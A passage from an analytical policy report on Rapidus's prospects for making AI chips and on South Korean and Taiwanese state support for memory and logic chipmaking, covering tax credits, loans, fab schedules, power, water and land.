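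So far, this interest has not led to large orders. In April 2025, Koike said Rapidus was talking to Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and dozens of others, according to Reuters' *Japan's Rapidus in talks with Apple, Google to mass-produce chips, Nikkei reports*. By July 2026 Rapidus had more than 60 prospects, but James found that none had committed to a volume order. No such order has become public since. In its December statement, reported in 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026), Rapidus still described the designers behind the higher requirements as potential customers.

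Fujitsu may be Rapidus's most concrete prospect for AI. TrendForce reported in November 2025 that Fujitsu was considering Rapidus for 1.4nm processors planned for use in 2029. These would be general-purpose processors (CPUs) for AI and scientific computing, not accelerators. Nvidia also works with Rapidus, but as a supplier of software that speeds up lithography calculations.

Rapidus can fairly reply that it's too early for volume orders. A designer first needs a finished kit, then a test chip, and then evidence that the foundry can make the chip at a decent yield. The first customer-designed test chips weren't due until late 2026. But AI chips have to go through the same steps. If the high-performance kit arrives around 2028, customers will probably need at least a year to finish and test a design, and a wafer then takes three months or more to process. Even without another delay, Rapidus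 is unlikely to make AI accelerators in volume before the second half of 2029.

### Can a newcomer reach a competitive yield?

TSMC has spent decades improving its processes and makes enough wafers to find rare faults quickly. Rapidus is starting with the hardest generation of chips so far. It plans to begin at 6,000 wafers per month and reach about 25,000 within a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up*. To do this, it has to install and tune more than 200 machines while learning how to use them together.

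Rapidus says that measuring and adjusting every wafer will shorten the learning period. That is plausible, because engineers learn less from a batch of identical failures than from the same number of wafers made with slightly different settings. But no one has tried the method across a whole leading-edge fab, and the problems with SRAM suggest that it has not yet made up for Rapidus's lack of experience. Even the people who described those problems thought Rapidus might eventually succeed at 2nm, perhaps after a delay of several years.

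Rapidus's 1.4nm plan depends on the same learning. DIGITIMES's *Rapidus reportedly plans second Hokkaido fab for 1.4nm chips* says Rapidus would start building another fab in fiscal 2027, though the company disputed that timeline. Its technology chief wants to cut its lag behind TSMC to about six months at 1nm. At 2nm, Rapidus's AI chips will at best arrive about two years after TSMC's first large production runs, so a 1.4nm start in 2029 looks optimistic.

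### The price of a wafer

Rapidus plans to charge about $20,000 for a 2nm wafer, less than TSMC, as Shilov (2026), in *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC*, reported. Press estimates commonly put TSMC's price at about $30,000. What matters to customers is the cost of a working die:

cost per working die = wafer price ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

If 60% of TSMC's dies work, Rapidus needs a yield of at least 40% to match TSMC's cost per working die. Below that, Rapidus's working dies cost more even though its wafers are cheaper. Rapidus could offer to charge only for working dies, but it would then bear the cost of the failures.

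The discount would do little to attract designers of AI accelerators. Epoch AI estimated that logic made up about 13% of component spending on AI chips in 2025, so a one-third discount on logic would cut the total by only about 4%. A designer could lose far more than that if a bad die ruined a package full of expensive memory. Available capacity is a better reason than price to choose Rapidus.

The planned price also looks too low to pay for the fab unless the state covers the early costs. Full production of 25,000 wafers per month at $20,000 each would bring in $6 billion a year, or about ¥960 billion. Spreading the ¥5 trillion investment over five years, a common accounting life for chipmaking machines, gives a cost of ¥1 trillion a year before wages, materials and electricity. If Rapidus never has to earn back the ¥2.35 trillion of state research money, that annual cost falls to about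 ¥530 billion and a profit becomes possible. A continued shortage might also let Rapidus charge more.

### More capital after 2027

Rapidus would still need money after reaching mass production, because chipmakers have to keep investing in new nodes. It wants more than ¥7 trillion (about $44 billion) for two nodes, which is less than TSMC plans to spend in 2026 alone. Rapidus aims for positive operating cash flow in fiscal 2029 and a stock market listing in fiscal 2031. According to Faisal, Nikkei thinks the later start for AI chips may make both targets harder to reach.

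Akazawa's promise of continued support addresses the concern that Rapidus will run out of money, at least while the government keeps that promise, but not the concern about cost. Stopping becomes harder as the state invests more, and each delay raises the cost. The government could use its option to take majority control to replace the management, but new managers would face the same technical problems.

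### How many AI chips could Rapidus make?

This rough estimate assumes that customers use Rapidus to make a chip like Nvidia's Rubin, with the same dies per wafer, packaging loss and H100-equivalents per chip as in the earlier estimates. A 2nm chip would probably be somewhat faster than Rubin. The table shows yearly output under three sets of assumptions.

| Outcome | Wafers per month for AI accelerators | Yield | Finished chips per wafer | Chips per year | H100-equivalents per year |
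|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan, every wafer for AI | 25,000 | 60% | 17 | 5.1 million | 43 million |
| Half the wafers for AI | 12,500 | 40% | 11 | 1.7 million | 14 million |
| Stuck at initial capacity, a third of it for AI | 2,000 | 20% | 6 | 140,000 | 1.2 million |

The first row is an upper limit, not a forecast. Reaching it would also require about 87,500 memory wafers a month, more than twice the capacity that METI lists for Micron's latest award in Hiroshima. It would also require packaging capacity for 37,500 wafers a month, more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025. Rapidus has only a pilot line for packaging, so it would have to build a large plant or send its wafers to companies that are already short of space.

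The range is wide because yield and volume tend to rise or fall together. Customers with large AI chips suffer most from poor yield and will stay away until it improves, but without their orders Rapidus gets less practice at improving it. A result between the second and third rows seems most likely by 2030, provided Rapidus solves its SRAM problem in the next year or so. If it doesn't, it will probably make no AI accelerators in volume by then.

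Rapidus could also partly succeed without making accelerators. It might reliably supply small orders of 2nm chips for robots, cars and communications equipment. That would serve Japan's security aims but add little to the supply of AI chips, except where those orders would otherwise have used TSMC's 2nm wafers. Rapidus might also sell packaging to other foundries' customers, which could help the supply of AI chips sooner if packaging stays scarce.

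Another company could also take over the plant. FACTA, a Japanese business magazine, has predicted that Rapidus will end up as a TSMC fab in Hokkaido. There is no sign that TSMC has agreed to this, and a TSMC takeover would defeat the purpose of creating a Japanese alternative. But it might be one of the better outcomes for the supply of AI chips, because an experienced foundry would get a finished cleanroom and could avoid much of the wait for a new one.

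## What does South Korea's support do for memory output?

South Korea supports memory production mainly with a tax credit worth a fifth of what large chipmakers spend on equipment, plus cheap loans and help with power and water. It gives Samsung and SK hynix almost no cash grants for fabs. In June 2026 the government set a goal of doubling the country's DRAM capacity in five years, and the two companies pledged 800 trillion won (about $600 billion at early December exchange rates) for four new memory fabs in the southwest. Those fabs will probably produce little before 2031. Until then, most new Korean memory will come from sites the companies were already building or had firm plans for.

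### Korea's weight in AI memory

Samsung and SK hynix hold about five-sixths of the HBM market and two-thirds of the DRAM market. Most of their DRAM fabs are in South Korea, although SK hynix has a large one in Wuxi, China.

SK hynix has lost much of its lead in HBM. Its share of HBM revenue fell from 64% to 50% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33% (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*). Samsung started shipping HBM4 commercially in February, using a newer generation of DRAM than its rivals used at first. Counterpoint expects Samsung to become the largest HBM supplier in 2027. A second strong supplier helps AI companies because more of Korea's DRAM wafers can then become HBM that Nvidia will accept.

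AI data centers also need more ordinary DRAM. They now have about two GPUs (the processors that run AI models) for every CPU, down from about four, according to Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Each CPU in a Vera Rubin rack has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

So far, this demand has raised prices much more than output. DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, but the amount of memory shipped grew only about 4%. Prices have also risen faster for ordinary DRAM than for HBM. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reports TrendForce's finding that SK hynix's large share of HBM held back its average price in the second quarter. Memory makers therefore have a reason to use new wafers for ordinary DRAM, so a subsidy for DRAM fabs doesn't guarantee more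 HBM.

### The tax credit

The tax credit is probably the largest part of Korea's support. At the start of 2023, a large company could deduct 8% of its spending on chipmaking equipment from its corporate tax. Parliament raised this to 15% in March 2023, in the K-Chips Act, and to 20% in February 2025. Small companies get 30%. A company that invests more than its average for the previous three years gets another 10% of the increase. Large companies also get a separate credit of 30% to 40% of their research spending.

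The investment credit has no ceiling, so the government never announces a total for it. The credit excludes land and ordinary buildings. If equipment makes up 70% of the 800 trillion won pledged for the southwest, the 20% credit would come to 112 trillion won, or about $84 billion. That is more than Japan's entire ¥10 trillion framework, though the companies would receive it over many years and only if they made the investments.

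A company can use the credit only against tax it owes. South Korea's minimum tax also keeps a large company's national corporate tax from falling below 17% of its taxable profit. The top rate is 25%, so credits can save a company at most about 8% of its profit in one year. It can carry unused credit forward for ten years. A company that buys 50 trillion won of equipment earns a credit of 10 trillion won, but it needs a taxable profit of 125 trillion won to use all of it in one year.

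Samsung probably earns enough now to use the tax credit immediately, with DRAM revenue of $72.8 billion in the third quarter. SK hynix could make little immediate use of new credits in 2023, when it had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won. The credit therefore pays out more slowly in a slump than in a boom, even though a slump is when memory companies cut the investment that would have prevented the next shortage.

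Lawmakers from both main parties have proposed another tax credit for companies that make and sell seven strategic products, including chips, in South Korea. The Korea Herald's *Tax credits for strategic product manufacturers, legal framework for mega-regional industrial zones* (2026) listed it as a proposed bill in November. The credit might do little for HBM, because so much HBM goes to Taiwan for packaging.

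### The packages of 2024 and 2025

In May 2024, the government announced a 26 trillion won package for the chip industry. It consisted mostly of loans:

- 17 trillion won of loans from the state-owned Korea Development Bank
- 1.1 trillion won for a fund that invests in suppliers and chip designers
- about 2.5 trillion won for roads, water and power
- about 5 trillion won for research and training over three years.

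The bank offered large companies interest rates up to one percentage point below its usual rates. If companies borrowed all 17 trillion won for ten years at the lowest rates, they would save 170 billion won a year. At a 5% discount rate, the ten years of savings are worth about 1.3 trillion won today, less than a tenth of the amount lent.

The government enlarged the package to 33 trillion won in April 2025 and raised the loans to 20 trillion won. It also added grants covering 30% to 50% of new investment by small and medium-sized suppliers of materials, parts and equipment. These are the program's clearest cash grants for factories, but Samsung and SK hynix are not eligible for them.

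The money for power lines may have been the most useful addition for memory output. The state agreed to pay 70% of the companies' costs for burying the lines to Yongin and Pyeongtaek, the two main sites for new fabs south of Seoul. The lines were expected to cost 1.8 trillion won, so the state's share would be about 1.3 trillion won, which is small compared with the cost of the fabs.

### The special law and the National Growth Fund

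Parliament passed a special semiconductor law in January 2026. It gives the government a legal basis for supporting chip clusters with power, water and roads, and creates a separate budget account for the industry. The law sets no spending total, so its effect depends on later budgets.

The National Growth Fund started in December 2025 with a target of 150 trillion won (about $113 billion) over five years. Half is to come from bonds that the government guarantees and half from banks, pension funds and other private investors. The original plan divided the money as follows:

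| Use | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| Low-interest loans | 50 |
| Loans and investment for infrastructure | 50 |
| Investment through other funds | 35 |
| Direct equity investment | 15 |

All of these uses are meant to earn the money back, so the cost to the state should be far below 150 trillion won. The plan set aside about 21 trillion won for chips and 30 trillion won for AI. The Korea Herald reports that the financial regulator has since drafted a change that would let the fund also support the space, aerospace and quantum industries. Without new money, that would leave less for the industries the fund already supports.

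Cheap loans also matter less to memory makers than they did in 2024. Samsung and SK hynix together took in $128 billion from DRAM in the third quarter. That is roughly 170 trillion won, more than the Growth Fund plans to provide in five years. Suppliers probably benefit more from the loans because their profits are much smaller.

### The June 2026 program

On June 29, 2026, President Lee Jae Myung announced three "mega-projects" for chips, AI data centers and physical AI (robots and other machines that use AI). The projects will cost 1,558 trillion won, according to *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026) on the government's website. The announcement also included the goal of doubling DRAM capacity, according to *South Korea unveils ambitious tech plan* (The Business Times, 2026).

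Almost all of the money for the southwestern chip cluster is supposed to come from companies. SK, Samsung and the American packaging company Amkor plan to invest 896 trillion won there in memory fabs, AI data centers and advanced packaging (Wang 2026, *South Korea's southwest chip hub grows from memory fabs*). This total appears to include the 800 trillion won for memory, which would pay for two Samsung fabs and two SK hynix fabs.

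Samsung also announced a much larger figure of 2,655 trillion won for all its investment in South Korea, which is about as large as the country's economic output in 2025. This figure covers Pyeongtaek and Yongin as well as the southwest, according to *Samsung commits KRW2,655 trillion to future industries, anchoring new Gwangju fab* (Chen, 2026). It overlaps with the regional total, so adding the two would count some fabs twice.

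The pledges are a poor guide to capacity. Four fabs for 800 trillion won would cost about $150 billion each, several times the usual cost of a leading-edge fab. Korean memory fabs are unusually large, but the figure probably also includes the cost of replacing machines over many years. Companies can also change their plans. Samsung stopped work on its fifth Pyeongtaek fab in early 2024, when memory sales were weak, and restarted it in November 2025.

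The state promised to supply power and water and to speed up permits. In August it also announced a 5 trillion won fund for suppliers. Parliament still has to approve the most important part, a law that would create special economic zones with faster permits and with tax and financial incentives.

| Measure | Main form of support | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% investment credit | Tax relief | In force |
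| Packages of 2024 and 2025, 33 trillion won | Mostly policy loans; some equity, infrastructure and supplier grants | Adopted; spending depends on yearly budgets and loan demand |
| Special semiconductor law | Infrastructure and a separate budget account | Enacted |
| National Growth Fund, 150 trillion won | Loans, equity and infrastructure finance | Operating; the total is a five-year target |
| Southwestern cluster, 896 trillion won | Company investment | Pledged |
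| Supplier fund, 5 trillion won | Capital for suppliers | Announced |
| Special economic zones | Faster permits, tax and financial incentives | Bill before parliament |
| Credit for chips made and sold in Korea | Tax relief | Bill before parliament |

### What doubling DRAM capacity would mean

Doubling capacity in five years requires growth of about 15% a year. The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so Korean memory makers could not keep up by adding capacity alone. They would also have to use more of their wafers for HBM or fit more data on each wafer, and chip designers might have to use less memory per unit of computing power.

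By rough industry estimates, fabs in South Korea process about a million DRAM wafers per month. If the country added capacity for another million and used a quarter of the added wafers for HBM, it could supply memory for about 15 million Rubin chips a year, assuming 3.5 memory wafers per logic wafer. Those chips would have the computing power of roughly 124 million H100s, five times what the world added in 2026. Making them would also require 71,000 logic wafers a month, more than two-fifths of TSMC's 3nm target.

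This is an upper estimate, because some dies fail and later AI chips will probably need more memory. The target may also refer to the amount of memory produced rather than the number of wafers, in which case better DRAM generations would provide part of the increase without new buildings.

### The fab schedule

The fabs that could increase memory output soonest are outside the new southwestern cluster. *초격차 반도체 생산능력 조기 확보* (권, 2026) reports that the June program also aims to speed up fabs already under construction.

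| Site | Company | Published schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Cheongju, M15X fab | SK hynix | Cleanroom opened in October 2025; production begins in 2026 |
| Yongin, first of four fabs | SK hynix | First cleanroom in February 2027, moved up from May |
| Pyeongtaek, fifth fab | Samsung | Operation in 2028 |
| Yongin, first of six fabs in a separate complex | Samsung | Operation in 2030 under the plan approved in 2024 |
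| Southwest, four fabs | Samsung and SK hynix | All four by about mid-2030 |

A new fab produces little memory when its cleanroom first opens. Counterpoint expects the main new memory fabs to start production only in 2028, which suggests that SK hynix's first Yongin fab will do little to relieve the shortage in 2027.

M15X is more useful in the short term because SK hynix built it mainly for HBM. The company is also building a 19 trillion won packaging plant in Cheongju, where it plans to stack and test memory. In January, it planned to finish the plant at the end of 2027. Turning more DRAM wafers into more HBM requires enough stacking and testing equipment.

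### Power, water and land

Local infrastructure can greatly delay a fab, as it did at Yongin. SK hynix chose the site in February 2019 but started building the first fab only six years later. It first had to acquire land and get permits, and the nearby city of Yeoju withheld approval for a water pipeline until November 2022. If the first cleanroom opens in February 2027, that will be eight years after SK hynix chose the site.

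A dispute over power supply caused a similar delay in Pyeongtaek. Residents of neighboring Anseong fought a transmission line to Samsung's fabs for about five years, until Samsung agreed in 2019 to pay for burying part of it. The dispute helps explain why the 2025 package included money for underground lines.

Yongin will need far more power and water than either project did at first. When all of Samsung's and SK hynix's planned fabs there are running, they are expected to use about 15 gigawatts of power, roughly 15% of South Korea's record peak demand. They would also need more than a million cubic metres of water a day, about 40 times as much as the new pipeline to Hiroshima's industrial park will carry. Gas plants near the site could supply some of the power, but much of it has to come over long transmission lines.

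The southwest has solar and wind power that the existing grid cannot always carry to Seoul, which is one reason to build there. The cluster could use some of that power locally. But fabs run day and night, so they also need storage or other power plants.

The main site is a former military airport in Gwangju. In *Samsung, SK hynix race to make Gwangju memory hub operational*, Chiang (2026) calls the goal of opening four fabs within four years ambitious and asks whether land, power, water, staff and suppliers can all be ready together. Using the airport could avoid years of buying land from many small owners, but four years would be half the time SK hynix needed at Yongin, and the law meant to speed up permits has not passed. The target of doubling capacity by mid-2031 therefore depends mostly on Cheongju, Pyeongtaek and Yongin.

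### The 52-hour week

South Korean law limits the working week to 52 hours, including overtime. Chip companies have long asked for an exception for researchers, arguing that the last stages of developing a chip require longer hours and that foreign competitors have more freedom. Parliament left this exception out of the special law in January 2026.

The idea of exempting some workers from limits on working hours came back in the plans for the southwest. *Ruling party introduces chip cluster bill as union opposes labor exemptions* (Jung, 2026) describes a proposal for people who develop new products or technologies and whose pay is in the top 3%. They could agree in writing with their employer on hours, breaks and overtime outside the usual limits. Lawmakers are also discussing looser rules on agency workers in manufacturing, and fixed-term contracts of up to four years instead of two.

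The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, which has more than a million members, opposes the bill and rejects the argument that industrial competitiveness requires weaker workers' rights. In July, Yi (2026) reported in *Labor deregulation push for megaproject zones sparks backlash* that unions also worry that an exception for a few zones will become normal elsewhere. The ruling Democratic Party responded in October by promising a second version of the bill without the labor exemptions. Its floor leader, Han Byung-do, said there would be no deadline.

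Since March 2025, the labor ministry has also let companies extend chip researchers' hours to up to 64 a week for three months and up to 60 for another three, if the researchers consent and the ministry approves.

Longer hours for researchers would do little to raise wafer output directly, because fabs already run around the clock in shifts. The extra hours could help a company develop a new generation of memory sooner. But the dispute over them could easily lose more time than they save if it delays the faster permits in the same bill.

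### Will there be too much memory?

The southwestern plan worried investors. Wang (2026) reported in *South Korea's chip hub push, led by Samsung, SK, draws KRW896 trillion* that a stock market selloff followed. Several large fabs opening at once could end the scarcity behind memory makers' record profits.

Long-term contracts are the main reason to expect a milder slump this time. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* reports that large buyers increasingly use them, and forecasts that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron will earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. These contracts also limit how fast prices can rise. According to TrendForce figures reported by 박, price caps apply to about half of all DRAM purchases. The contracts protect chipmakers less if buyers renegotiate them in a slump, as chip customers have done before.

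Samsung's halt at Pyeongtaek suggests that the companies could respond to falling prices by finishing a building and leaving part of it empty. That would limit the glut, but much of the promised capacity might arrive late or never. Having land, power and water ready would still be useful, because a company could add machines faster when demand returned.

Investors and AI developers have opposite interests in memory prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory will take up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. A fall in memory prices would therefore free a lot of money for more AI chips.

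### Samsung's foundry

Samsung could also increase the supply of AI chips by making their logic dies. The investment tax credit covers its foundry equipment as well as its memory equipment. But Samsung has only 6% of foundry revenue, and that includes phone chips and many other products, so the company makes only a small part of the world's AI logic dies.

Samsung has some AI customers. It makes Nvidia's Groq chips, which are designed to run trained models quickly, and processors for the Korean startup Rebellions. In July 2025 it also won a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI6 chip, but it plans to make the chip in Taylor, Texas, where Korean subsidies for domestic fabs would not directly increase output.

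A better yield could increase output faster than a new fab. For a chip like Rubin, raising the yield from 20% to 60% would nearly triple output without another cleanroom. A tax credit for equipment helps with this only if a lack of machines, rather than problems with the process, causes the shortfall.

Korean policy priorities have also moved toward memory. In March 2023, the government presented Samsung's Yongin complex as a huge cluster for logic chips. By June 2026, most of the new money in Samsung's southwestern plan was for memory. The shift makes sense given current profits and shortages, but it leaves AI companies almost as dependent on TSMC as before. For now, the surest contribution Samsung's foundry makes to AI chips is producing base dies for the company's own HBM4.

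### Taxes from the chip boom

The chip boom has brought South Korea so much tax revenue that parliament has approved money for a new Future Fund. The fund will start in 2027 with about 201.5 trillion won ($151 billion), according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). In August, estimates had put it at 100 trillion won or more.

The fund gets its money mainly from what the government calls windfall revenue. Officials calculate a benchmark for the coming year from the average growth of tax revenue over the past ten years. For example, if revenue of 400 trillion won normally grew 6% a year, the benchmark would be 424 trillion won. If officials expected revenue of 500 trillion won, they would transfer the 76 trillion won above the benchmark to the fund. When revenue falls below the benchmark, the government can move money back into the general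 budget.

In September, the government proposed putting 162.3 trillion won into a fund, including 158.5 trillion won of windfall revenue. After parliament passed the 2027 budget on December 2, the budget ministry said it expected to add 39.2 trillion won from revenue above the official forecast for the year. The ministry still has to transfer that money and set up the fund.

At this point in the cycle, the state appears to collect far more money from the chip industry than it gives. Even if chipmakers bought 150 trillion won of equipment in 2027, the 20% credit would come to 30 trillion won, less than a fifth of the windfall. The windfall is the above-trend revenue from all taxes, so it includes some money from other companies and from workers, and leaves out the ordinary taxes that chipmakers would have paid anyway.

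A company can receive a subsidy even while paying more tax than ever. When Samsung decides whether to add a production line, it compares the extra profit with the extra cost, and the credit lowers that cost by up to a fifth. Samsung's total tax bill doesn't change that comparison, though record profits make it more likely that Samsung would build the line without the credit.

Only part of the Future Fund is likely to return to the chip industry. In July, the president's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, said the government would use the fund for the three mega-projects as well as housing and jobs for young people (Yi, 2026, *Government eyes new fund to invest tax windfall from AI-driven chip boom*). The plan also includes regional development, education and seven growth industries (Jun, 2026, *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*). Regional education officials object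 to a related reform that ends their fixed 20.79% share of national taxes.

Korea Pro's *South Korea’s 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026) warns that the windfalls may disappear from 2029 onward, when the southwest would need much of its new power and water supply. The government could save money for those years, but if chip profits fell, it would also have a reason to spend the savings on the general budget.

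## How does Taiwan support chipmaking without large grants?

Taiwan supports chipmaking mainly through tax credits and science parks, where the state provides land, water and power. It pays no large cash grants for fabs. By a rough estimate, TSMC's tax credits for 2025 were worth at most NT$89 billion (about $2.8 billion), or 7% of its capital spending that year. Sites, electricity and engineers matter more for output than the tax credits do, because TSMC already has the money and the customers for more fabs.

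### How the state founded TSMC

Taiwan's government set up the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973 to bring new technology to local companies. ITRI licensed a chipmaking process from the American company RCA in 1976, sent engineers to RCA's plants for training and built a pilot line in Taiwan. In 1980 it spun off UMC, now Taiwan's second-largest foundry. The government opened its first science park, in Hsinchu, the same year.

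TSMC followed in 1987. The state provided about 48% of the capital and the Dutch company Philips about 28%. Private Taiwanese investors provided the rest, some only after ministers pressed them. Morris Chang, ITRI's president, became TSMC's chairman, and the company began production in a fab that ITRI had built with public money.

Japan is now doing something similar with Rapidus, but TSMC had an easier start because it used technology about two generations behind the industry's leaders and offered a service that no other company specialized in.

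The state has since sold most of its shares. It still owns about 6.4% of TSMC through the National Development Fund, whose representative holds one of the ten seats on TSMC's board. TSMC (2026) reported a net profit of NT$1,718 billion for 2025, so the state's share of the profit was about NT$110 billion, though TSMC pays out only part of that as dividends.

### The tax credits

In January 2023, the legislature passed Article 10-2 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation, often called Taiwan's chips act. It lets a company deduct from its income tax 25% of its spending on advanced research and 5% of its spending on new equipment for advanced manufacturing. Both credits end on December 31, 2029, according to Taipei Times' *Legislature passes R&D tax break bill* (2023).

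The conditions exclude most companies:

- Research spending must reach NT$6 billion and 6% of revenue in the same year.
- For the equipment credit, spending on advanced equipment must also reach NT$10 billion.
- The company must still pay an effective tax rate of at least 15% after credits.
- It must hold a key position in an international supply chain.
- It must have had no serious environmental, labor or food-safety violations in the past three years.

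The research threshold is the hardest for most companies to meet. When the economics ministry proposed the rule, Taipei Times (2023) reported that Taiwan's 100 largest companies spent an average of only NT$3 billion a year on research. The supply-chain condition is looser. According to KPMG's summary of the final rules, a company meets it if its product significantly influences any link of a supply chain that spans two or more countries.

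The official list of eligible research covers chip design, logic and memory processes, advanced packaging, and equipment for making chips at 7nm and below. It also includes research in other industries, such as electric vehicles. According to *台版晶片法補貼門檻定案 2024年正式適用*, the draft rules counted only research in Taiwan, with some allowance for joint projects, and excluded work that merely improves existing products or processes.

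The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025) limits each credit to 30% of the tax a company owes for the year and all its credits together to 50%. A company can use the Article 10-2 credits only against tax for the same year, whereas South Korea lets companies carry theirs forward. This makes Taiwan's credits especially weak for memory makers. Nanya, the largest Taiwanese DRAM company, spent almost 14% of its revenue on research in 2022, enough to meet the research threshold. But it lost money in 2023 and 2024, so it owed little or no tax to deduct the credits from.

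Few companies apply for the tax incentives under Taiwan's Chip Act. TrendForce's *Four Semiconductor Applicants for Taiwan's Chip Act Tax Incentives* (2024) counted four applicants in the first year, reportedly including TSMC and the chip designer MediaTek. 中央社's *台版晶片法租稅優惠邁入第3年 經部：今年共5家申請* (2026) reported five that year. The Ministry of Economic Affairs keeps applicants' names confidential, so outsiders have to estimate what TSMC receives.

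### What the credits are worth to TSMC

The best starting point is the accounts of TSMC's Taiwanese parent company, which leave out most of the income of its foreign subsidiaries. The table below assumes that the tax bill is Taiwan's standard 20% rate applied to operating income, and that NT$600 billion of TSMC's worldwide capital spending of about NT$1,280 billion paid for qualifying equipment in Taiwan.

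| TSMC's parent company in 2025 | NT$ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 3,784 |
| Research spending | 237 |
| Operating income | 1,906 |
| Tax before credits, at 20% | 381 |
| Research credit, if all research qualifies (25% of 237) | 59 |
| Equipment credit (5% of an assumed 600) | 30 |
| Both credits | 89 |
| Limit on each credit (30% of tax) | 114 |
| Limit on all credits together (50% of tax) | 191 |
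| Most that TSMC can deduct and still pay a 15% rate | 95 |

The 15% minimum tax rate therefore determines how much a company can claim. A company that pays 20% before credits can use credits worth at most 5% of its profit, which is a quarter of its tax bill, so it would never reach the 50% limit. In this example, TSMC's credits are just under that maximum and would reach it if its qualifying equipment cost about NT$720 billion.

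The actual credits were probably smaller than NT$89 billion. In 2025, the tax authorities approved NT$49.25 billion of credits on NT$254 billion of research spending under the whole statute, according to 中央社's *財部：去年研發支出抵減稅額近492.5億元創新高* (2026). These approvals probably cover earlier tax years, but they include every company that claimed a research credit. They average 19% of spending, which is between the 25% rate of Article 10-2 and the 10% or 15% rate of the ordinary research credit. If companies received those rates in full, Article 10-2 accounted for roughly NT$28 billion to NT$40 billion of the total.

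Without Article 10-2, TSMC could still have claimed the ordinary credit, which at 15% would have been worth up to NT$36 billion in 2025. Even on the generous assumptions in the table, the 2023 law added only about NT$54 billion ($1.7 billion), or 4% of TSMC's capital spending that year.

The 6% research threshold may soon become a problem for TSMC. The parent company's research spending fell from 6.9% of revenue in 2024 to 6.3% in 2025, because revenue grew faster. TSMC expects sales to grow by more than 40% in 2026. To stay above 6%, it would have to raise research spending by about a third, after a 19% increase in 2025. If it falls short, it loses both credits for the year and must use the ordinary research credit. The government could avoid this by changing the threshold, which it promised from the start to review.

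Taiwan's 5% credit is also small compared with South Korea's 20% credit or Japan's grants. For a fab with $14 billion of equipment, Taiwan's credit is worth up to $700 million and South Korea's up to $2.8 billion.

### Research programs and pilot lines

Taiwan's direct spending on chips goes to research and design. Its main program, the Taiwan Chip-based Industrial Innovation Program, has a planned budget of NT$300 billion ($9.5 billion) through 2033. That is a quarter more than TSMC's parent company spent on research in 2025 alone.

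Taipei Times' *Taiwan steps up chip R&D, homegrown design software* (2026) describes two projects that run from 2024 to 2028. The hardware project pays for equipment at seven university chip institutes and for a line to test processes below 1nm. ITRI will also build a pilot line for startups and other small companies that need trial runs of a few wafers. The software project develops chip-design tools, including tools for advanced packaging, where the large foreign suppliers are less dominant.

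TSMC is donating used 300-millimetre equipment to ITRI for a pilot laboratory. ITRI plans to finish the building by the end of 2027 and open it in phases from early 2028, according to Chuang's *Taiwan's chip research agencies overlap on two new 300mm fabs* (2026). TSMC started production in ITRI's fab in the 1980s, but the new lines are far too small to add capacity in the same way.

The government's total technology budget for 2027 is NT$182.3 billion, about 9.5% more than in 2026. The largest increase goes to AI computing centers under Taiwanese control (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan unveils four semiconductor pillars for Smart Nation 2.0 plan*). The state will therefore buy more AI chips, but this spending will not increase their supply.

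The economics ministry also subsidizes chip design. Taiwan News reported that it awarded NT$1.3 billion to 28 projects in the first ten months of 2025 and planned to raise funding to NT$2 billion in 2026. The chips designed in these projects will also need foundry wafers. None of the programs adds volume production, though better packaging tools or processes could increase output in the 2030s.

### Land

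Science parks are the oldest part of Taiwan's support and probably still the most useful to chipmakers. The park authorities acquire land, prepare it for building and lease it to companies. They also build roads and wastewater plants, arrange water and power, and handle many of the permits. PwC's *Corporate* (2025) also lists tax incentives for companies in the parks. A chipmaker gets a site next to its suppliers without having to acquire the land, whereas SK hynix had to acquire its own at Yongin.

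But the parks have become harder to expand. In October 2023, TSMC gave up a site in a planned extension of the Longtan park, near Hsinchu, after residents protested against the compulsory purchase of their land. TSMC had considered using the site to make one of its next advanced nodes. It chose Taichung for 1.4nm instead, but the park there needed a golf course's land, and the city's planning review was slow, partly because of concerns about water and power.

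Packaging plants have had similar problems. In 2024, TSMC stopped work on one of two planned packaging plants in Chiayi after builders found archaeological remains, and continued with the other. That August, it bought an old display factory in Tainan for about NT$17 billion to convert it for packaging. Using an existing building saves time, which is worth far more to TSMC than a small tax credit while packaging is scarce.

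TSMC's plans for 13 more advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan depend on land of this kind. They include several phases of 2nm fabs in the Hsinchu and Kaohsiung parks. Kaohsiung, in the south, offered a former oil refinery site, which the state oil company had to clean up first.

### Water and electricity

Water shortages have threatened chip production but have not yet caused major losses. In 2021, Taiwan had its worst drought in more than fifty years. The government stopped irrigating over 70,000 hectares of farmland and told fabs in the driest areas to use up to 15% less water. Chipmakers trucked in water and kept producing. In effect, the state gave chipmakers priority over farmers and compensated the farmers. This support doesn't appear in any chip budget. The government has since added pipelines and plants that clean wastewater for industry.

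Electricity is a bigger limit on growth. TSMC used about 25 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, an average of almost 3 gigawatts and close to 9% of Taiwan's consumption. S&P Global has projected that TSMC's share could reach about 24% by 2030. TSMC's electricity use grows faster than its wafer output because newer nodes need more EUV exposures, and EUV machines use a lot of power.

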